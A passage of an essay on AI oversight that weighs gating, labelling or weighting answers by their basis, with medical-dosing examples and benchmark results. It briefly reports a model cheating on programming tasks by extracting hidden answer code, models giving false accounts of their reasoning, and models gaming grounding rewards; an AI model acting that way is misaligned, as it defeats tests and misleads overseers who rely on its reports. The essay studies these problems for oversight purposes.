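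Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On its test of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more mistakes. People probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who knows a fifth of the answers and defers to a model that is right 75% of the time will score about 80% without catching any of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same strategy beats the model alone by only 0.2 points.

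The study is good evidence that people without expertise struggle to check a model's answers, though specialists might do much better. It is weaker evidence that non-experts should look at the basis instead, because it didn't test that, and the help participants did receive made no overall difference. Someone who can't judge an answer about surgery may be equally unable to judge whether a surgical paper supports it. But some facts about the basis are easier to check. For example, finding out whether a system opened a patient's record takes no medical knowledge.

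### Two systems with the same score

To illustrate the second premise, suppose two systems decide whether patients should get the standard dose of a drug or a reduced one. System A reads each patient's record and makes a mistake 10% of the time. System B always recommends the standard dose. In the test, 10% of patients need the reduced dose, so both systems score 90%.

The hospital then opens a kidney clinic, where 40% of patients need the reduced dose. System A still gets 90% right, while system B falls to 60%.

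| Patients who need the reduced dose | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% |

In the first row, where almost everyone needs the standard dose, system B makes fewer mistakes than system A despite its bad basis. It is still wrong about every patient who needs the reduced dose. An overseer who rejected system B in this case would accept more errors overall to avoid the most predictable ones. That could be sensible if too high a dose does much more harm than too low a dose.

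The example also assumes that system A makes mistakes equally often with both kinds of patient. Suppose instead that it is wrong for 5% of the patients who need the standard dose and 55% of those who need the reduced one. It still scores 90% on the test, but only 75% at the kidney clinic. Reading the record therefore protects system A only to the extent that it reads unusual records well.

Testers could expose system B without considering its basis by scoring the two groups of patients separately. It would get 100% on one and 0% on the other. This is a serious alternative to basis scoring and often takes less work, but the testers have to know beforehand which cases are unusual and what the right answers are. They could also change the kidney results in a record and ask again. System B would never change its answer, like the program that called every pair of drugs harmless.

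Real medical models seem to fall somewhere between the two systems. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of case descriptions. The second in each pair changes only the key evidence, so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 54% of the original cases. On the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time and gave the new correct one about 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 61% of the time. These cases were deliberately hard, with two diagnoses that had been almost equally likely, so the models probably do better with ordinary patients.

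Models also have trouble when the evidence is an image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and swapped each image for one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 still did far better than the 20% expected from random guessing, so it must have been using the images at least some of the time.

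The closest thing to system B is a model described in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small text-only model on the written questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. Since it couldn't see the X-rays, it must have been using patterns in how the questions were written, which would be no help with a real patient.

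Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This makes the scores a questionable measure of how well models interpret images, but it doesn't establish that the models ignore images when they have them. Like the doctor with a scan and a blood test, a model could be using the image even though the text would have been enough.

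### Finding the source of an error

The third premise also favors system A. If system A recommends the wrong dose because a clerk mistyped the patient's weight, the hospital can correct the record, whereas system B's mistakes can't be traced to a faulty record.

An overseer may not be able to reliably work out the source of a wrong answer from the answer itself. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, has rules that vary by state. If a model gets Ohio's income limit wrong but its figure matches Kentucky's, it may have confused the two. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) applied this method to nine models' answers about Medicaid. At first, 58.6% of the wrong answers matched only the rules of other states. After Feng added more rules to the comparison, the figure was 33.1%. Chance matches would explain only part of this drop.

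Feng concludes that an answer's value can't identify its source when several sources share that value. Tracing errors therefore depends on a record of which documents the system opened. For this purpose, a post-rationalized citation would be worse than no citation, because the investigator would be checking a document that had nothing to do with the mistake.

### Proofs that need no pedigree

The clearest counterexample to basis scoring comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct because it met four criteria:

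1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis correctly expresses the hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the same as that statement.
4. Independent checking programs accept the proof.

None of the criteria concerns who or what produced the proof, or how. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. The certificate would therefore be just as good if the author had been trying to deceive everyone, or had found the proof by luck.

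The checks did examine what the theorem rests on, as a defender of basis scoring might point out. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the axioms that the proof depends on and finds only Lean's three standard ones. But the checks confirm only that these axioms logically support the theorem. They don't examine how someone found the proof. Mathematicians also want to understand the proof, and Rubinstein is writing a guide for them. The proof was certain before anyone had finished explaining it, since a draft from November 22 runs to 265 pages and still leaves 13 steps as unproved hypotheses.

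The better reply is that few answers come with anything like a proof. Even software tests cover only some of the cases a program has to handle. METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of programming tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reports that its estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. Unlike a valid proof, which remains valid even if its author copied it, a program that passes its tests because its author saw the answers may fail on the next input.

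### Readers who open the source

Another objection is that a reader who checks a citation needs the document to support the answer and can ignore whether the model used it. As in the Berlin example, she finds good evidence in the document even if the model answered from memory.

This seems right when the source is reliable and typical, but it can fail when sources disagree. Suppose a retriever finds ten guidelines, nine recommending 5 milligrams of a drug and one recommending 10. A model that remembers 10 milligrams and looks for a document that agrees will cite the one that recommends 10. That citation will pass any test of whether the source supports the answer, and a reader who opens it will find the same dose. To notice the problem, she would need to see the other nine guidelines or know that the model chose this one because it agreed.

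Even here, a test of use might not be necessary. A program could search the retrieved documents for ones that contradict the answer, without determining what influenced the model. This would also catch a model that did take its answer from the tenth guideline, whereas a test of use would pass that model.

The objection also applies only to readers who check answers. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who spent 20 minutes checking each answer still became more confident in wrong ones. Most users will spend less time and will treat the presence of a citation as the evidence.

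### Right answers thrown away

A gate that rejects poorly supported answers will reject some true ones, which was Bentham's complaint about the courts. Suppose that 70% of a system's poorly supported answers are right. Rejecting 100 of them prevents 30 errors but loses 70 right answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

A strict evidence requirement could reject nearly every answer. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EviDial*, studied tests in which models read an interview and judge whether the person has symptoms of depression. In their example, a model answers that someone has no trouble sleeping, which matches the person's questionnaire, but the interview never mentioned sleep. Across three models and four ways of prompting them, between 69% and 97% of the correct answers lacked enough evidence in the interview.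 The estimate covers only 87 cases and relies mostly on AI judges to decide what counts as enough evidence.

The test was often the problem. One collection of interviews had enough evidence to judge 74% of the symptoms, but another had enough to judge only 2%. A model could pass a gate on the second collection only by declining to answer.

It may be right to reject a correct answer that has a weak basis. Xu and colleagues point out that a model could earn credit by learning that most people in a collection report no sleep problems, and its accuracy would then not show how well it would do with other people. A doctor would ask the patient about sleep. Similarly, Anthropic recovered eight of its 11 rejected answers by running the questions again. Rejecting an answer does little harm when it leads to a better-supported one, as it can whenever someone can ask the patient or open the record. If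 no better evidence exists, rejecting the answer does lose something useful, and an uncertain answer with a warning may be better than none.

### An overseer is not a jury

The rules of evidence are an attractive model for oversight, but several of the reasons behind them apply poorly to AI.

Overseers can test an AI system on thousands of cases with known answers, so they have less need to sort evidence into types the way judges do with hearsay. A court can't test a witness like this, because it can't restage a crash a hundred times to see how often the witness gets the car's color right.

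Some of the rules also exist to protect jurors from evidence they might overvalue. The analogy with jurors is closer when the overseers are ordinary people than when the overseer is a specialist, or a program that gives each kind of evidence a fixed weight. The freelancers who trusted GPT-4 about surgery were in much the same position as jurors listening to an expert.

Cross-examination has no good equivalent either. Anyone can question a model for as long as they like, but its account of how it reached an answer may be false, as happened in the experiments with planted hints. A gate that relied on that account would be as easy to pass as the personal knowledge rule. The tests for expert evidence and the proposed Rule 707 fit better, because an overseer can apply them to a whole system before it answers anyone.

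Most uses of AI also don't raise the issue of fairness to a defendant. People object to holding a rodeo spectator liable because of what the rest of the crowd did, but nobody suffers that kind of injustice when a model guesses the capital of Germany. The objection does apply when an answer decides something about a person. If a system denies a woman benefits because most applicants from her town are ineligible, without reading her application, she has the same complaint as the spectator, even if she is ineligible too.

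### Four wrong flags in five

The most practical objection is that overseers can't reliably tell which answers are ill-based. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 8% of them are ill-based. A detector catches 70% of these but also wrongly flags 25% of the well-based answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-based | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Well-based | 230 | 690 | 920 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

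Only 56 of the 286 flags, about 20%, are right. The numbers are invented, but 8% is close to the share of answers from memory that Abbas and colleagues measured in one mid-sized model. For most flags to be right, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 25% to about 6% while still catching as many ill-based answers.

If this detector were used as a gate, it would discard 230 well-based answers along with 56 ill-based ones. Using it as a label would put an unjustified warning on almost a quarter of the answers users read, and they would probably learn to ignore the warnings. By the break-even rule for warnings, the detector would be worth using only if missing an ill-based answer were more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

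The same detector could still help choose which answers a person should check. Checking at random turns up one ill-based answer in every 12 or 13, while checking only flagged answers turns up one in every five. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker would read the 286 that were flagged and find 70% of the ill-based ones. False alarms would take some of the checker's time but wouldn't cause good answers to be discarded.

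Using the detector as a weight should be safer if its errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. They may not be random, since the best detectors Abbas and colleagues tested mainly measured what a model already knew. An overseer who subtracted points on that evidence would penalize models for being well informed, even when they had read the document.

Tests of a whole system avoid much of this problem, because they don't have to classify answers that users receive. An overseer can edit the relevant fact in 400 documents and count how many answers ignore the change. If 32 do, the true rate for such edits is probably between about 5% and 11%. That is precise enough to compare two systems, or to reject one like system B, which would ignore every edit. Tests of this kind don't show what the model relies on when its memory and the document agree.

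### Which role for which task

These arguments favor different roles for different tasks.

| Task | Defensible role for the basis |
|---|---|
| Proofs that a computer can check | None |
| Tests of a model's ability | Gate on answers, with a second attempt where possible |
| Decisions that depend on a person's record | Gate on the system, before anyone uses it |
| Comparing or training models | A modest weight |
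| Answers for readers who can open the sources | Label |
| Ideas that someone will test later | Label at most |

The case for a gate is strongest in tests of ability, because a leaked answer, like a memorized one, doesn't show how well a model will do on new problems. Testers can also often see how the model got the answer, because they control the files and websites it can reach. A gate is also defensible for medical records and benefit claims if it applies to the system as a whole. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy any system whose recommendations stay the same when the kidney results change. Rejecting individual recommendations because a detector flags them as suspicious would be much harder to defend.

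Giving the basis some weight in the score makes sense where overseers compare many answers and can tolerate some mistakes about each. The weight should probably stay small in training, since models can learn to game a reward for grounding. Overseers can also give more weight to whether the evidence supports the answer than to whether the model used it, because support is easier to measure. For research ideas, scoring the basis at all may do harm. If a chemist is going to test a suggested compound anyway, it matters little whether the model found it in a paper or guessed, though a label saying which might help her decide which compound to test first.

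Labels work best when they report something that ordinary software has recorded. A system's logs can show that it retrieved no documents, or that it opened a patient's record before recommending a dose, and a label based on those logs will almost always be accurate. A label saying that the answer "probably came from memory" depends on a detector, and with the detector in the example it would be wrong four times out of five. Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the record affected the answer, because a system can open a record and then recommend the dose it would have recommended anyway.
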